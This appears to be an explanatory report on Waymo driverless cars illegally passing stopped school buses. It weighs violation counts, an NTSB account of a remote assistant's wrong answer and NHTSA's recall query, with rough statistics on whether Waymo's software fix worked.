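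School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count of violations had reached 24 by mid-January. If the five new violations all happened after the 19-incident letter, they occurred over roughly five school weeks. At the old rate, we would expect an average of 7.5 violations in that time, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. The figures were therefore compatible with some improvement or none.

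At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a human remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Fixing the software's priorities could not have prevented this mistake, and a simulation would not have revealed it if it assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly.

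On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

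If Austin had about 22 school weeks between March and early November, and police cited every violation, then no citations in that period would put the 95% upper bound at 3/22, or 0.14 violations a week. That is less than a tenth of the old rate and would be good evidence that Waymo's later changes had worked. But police do not cite every violation, and the first violation in Waymo's recall report led to no citation. The bound also depends on how often the cars still meet school buses.

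Waymo handled some other defects by restricting where its cars drove. It limited motorway driving while it developed a fix to stop cars from entering closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA notice. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to deal with flooded roads, according to another NHTSA notice. Such restrictions reduce the risk while the company gathers evidence that a fix works.

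For school buses, a developer would need to show how many times each software version met a bus with its signals active, how often the car passed illegally, and how often a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's public summary omits the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot yet calculate the failure rate.
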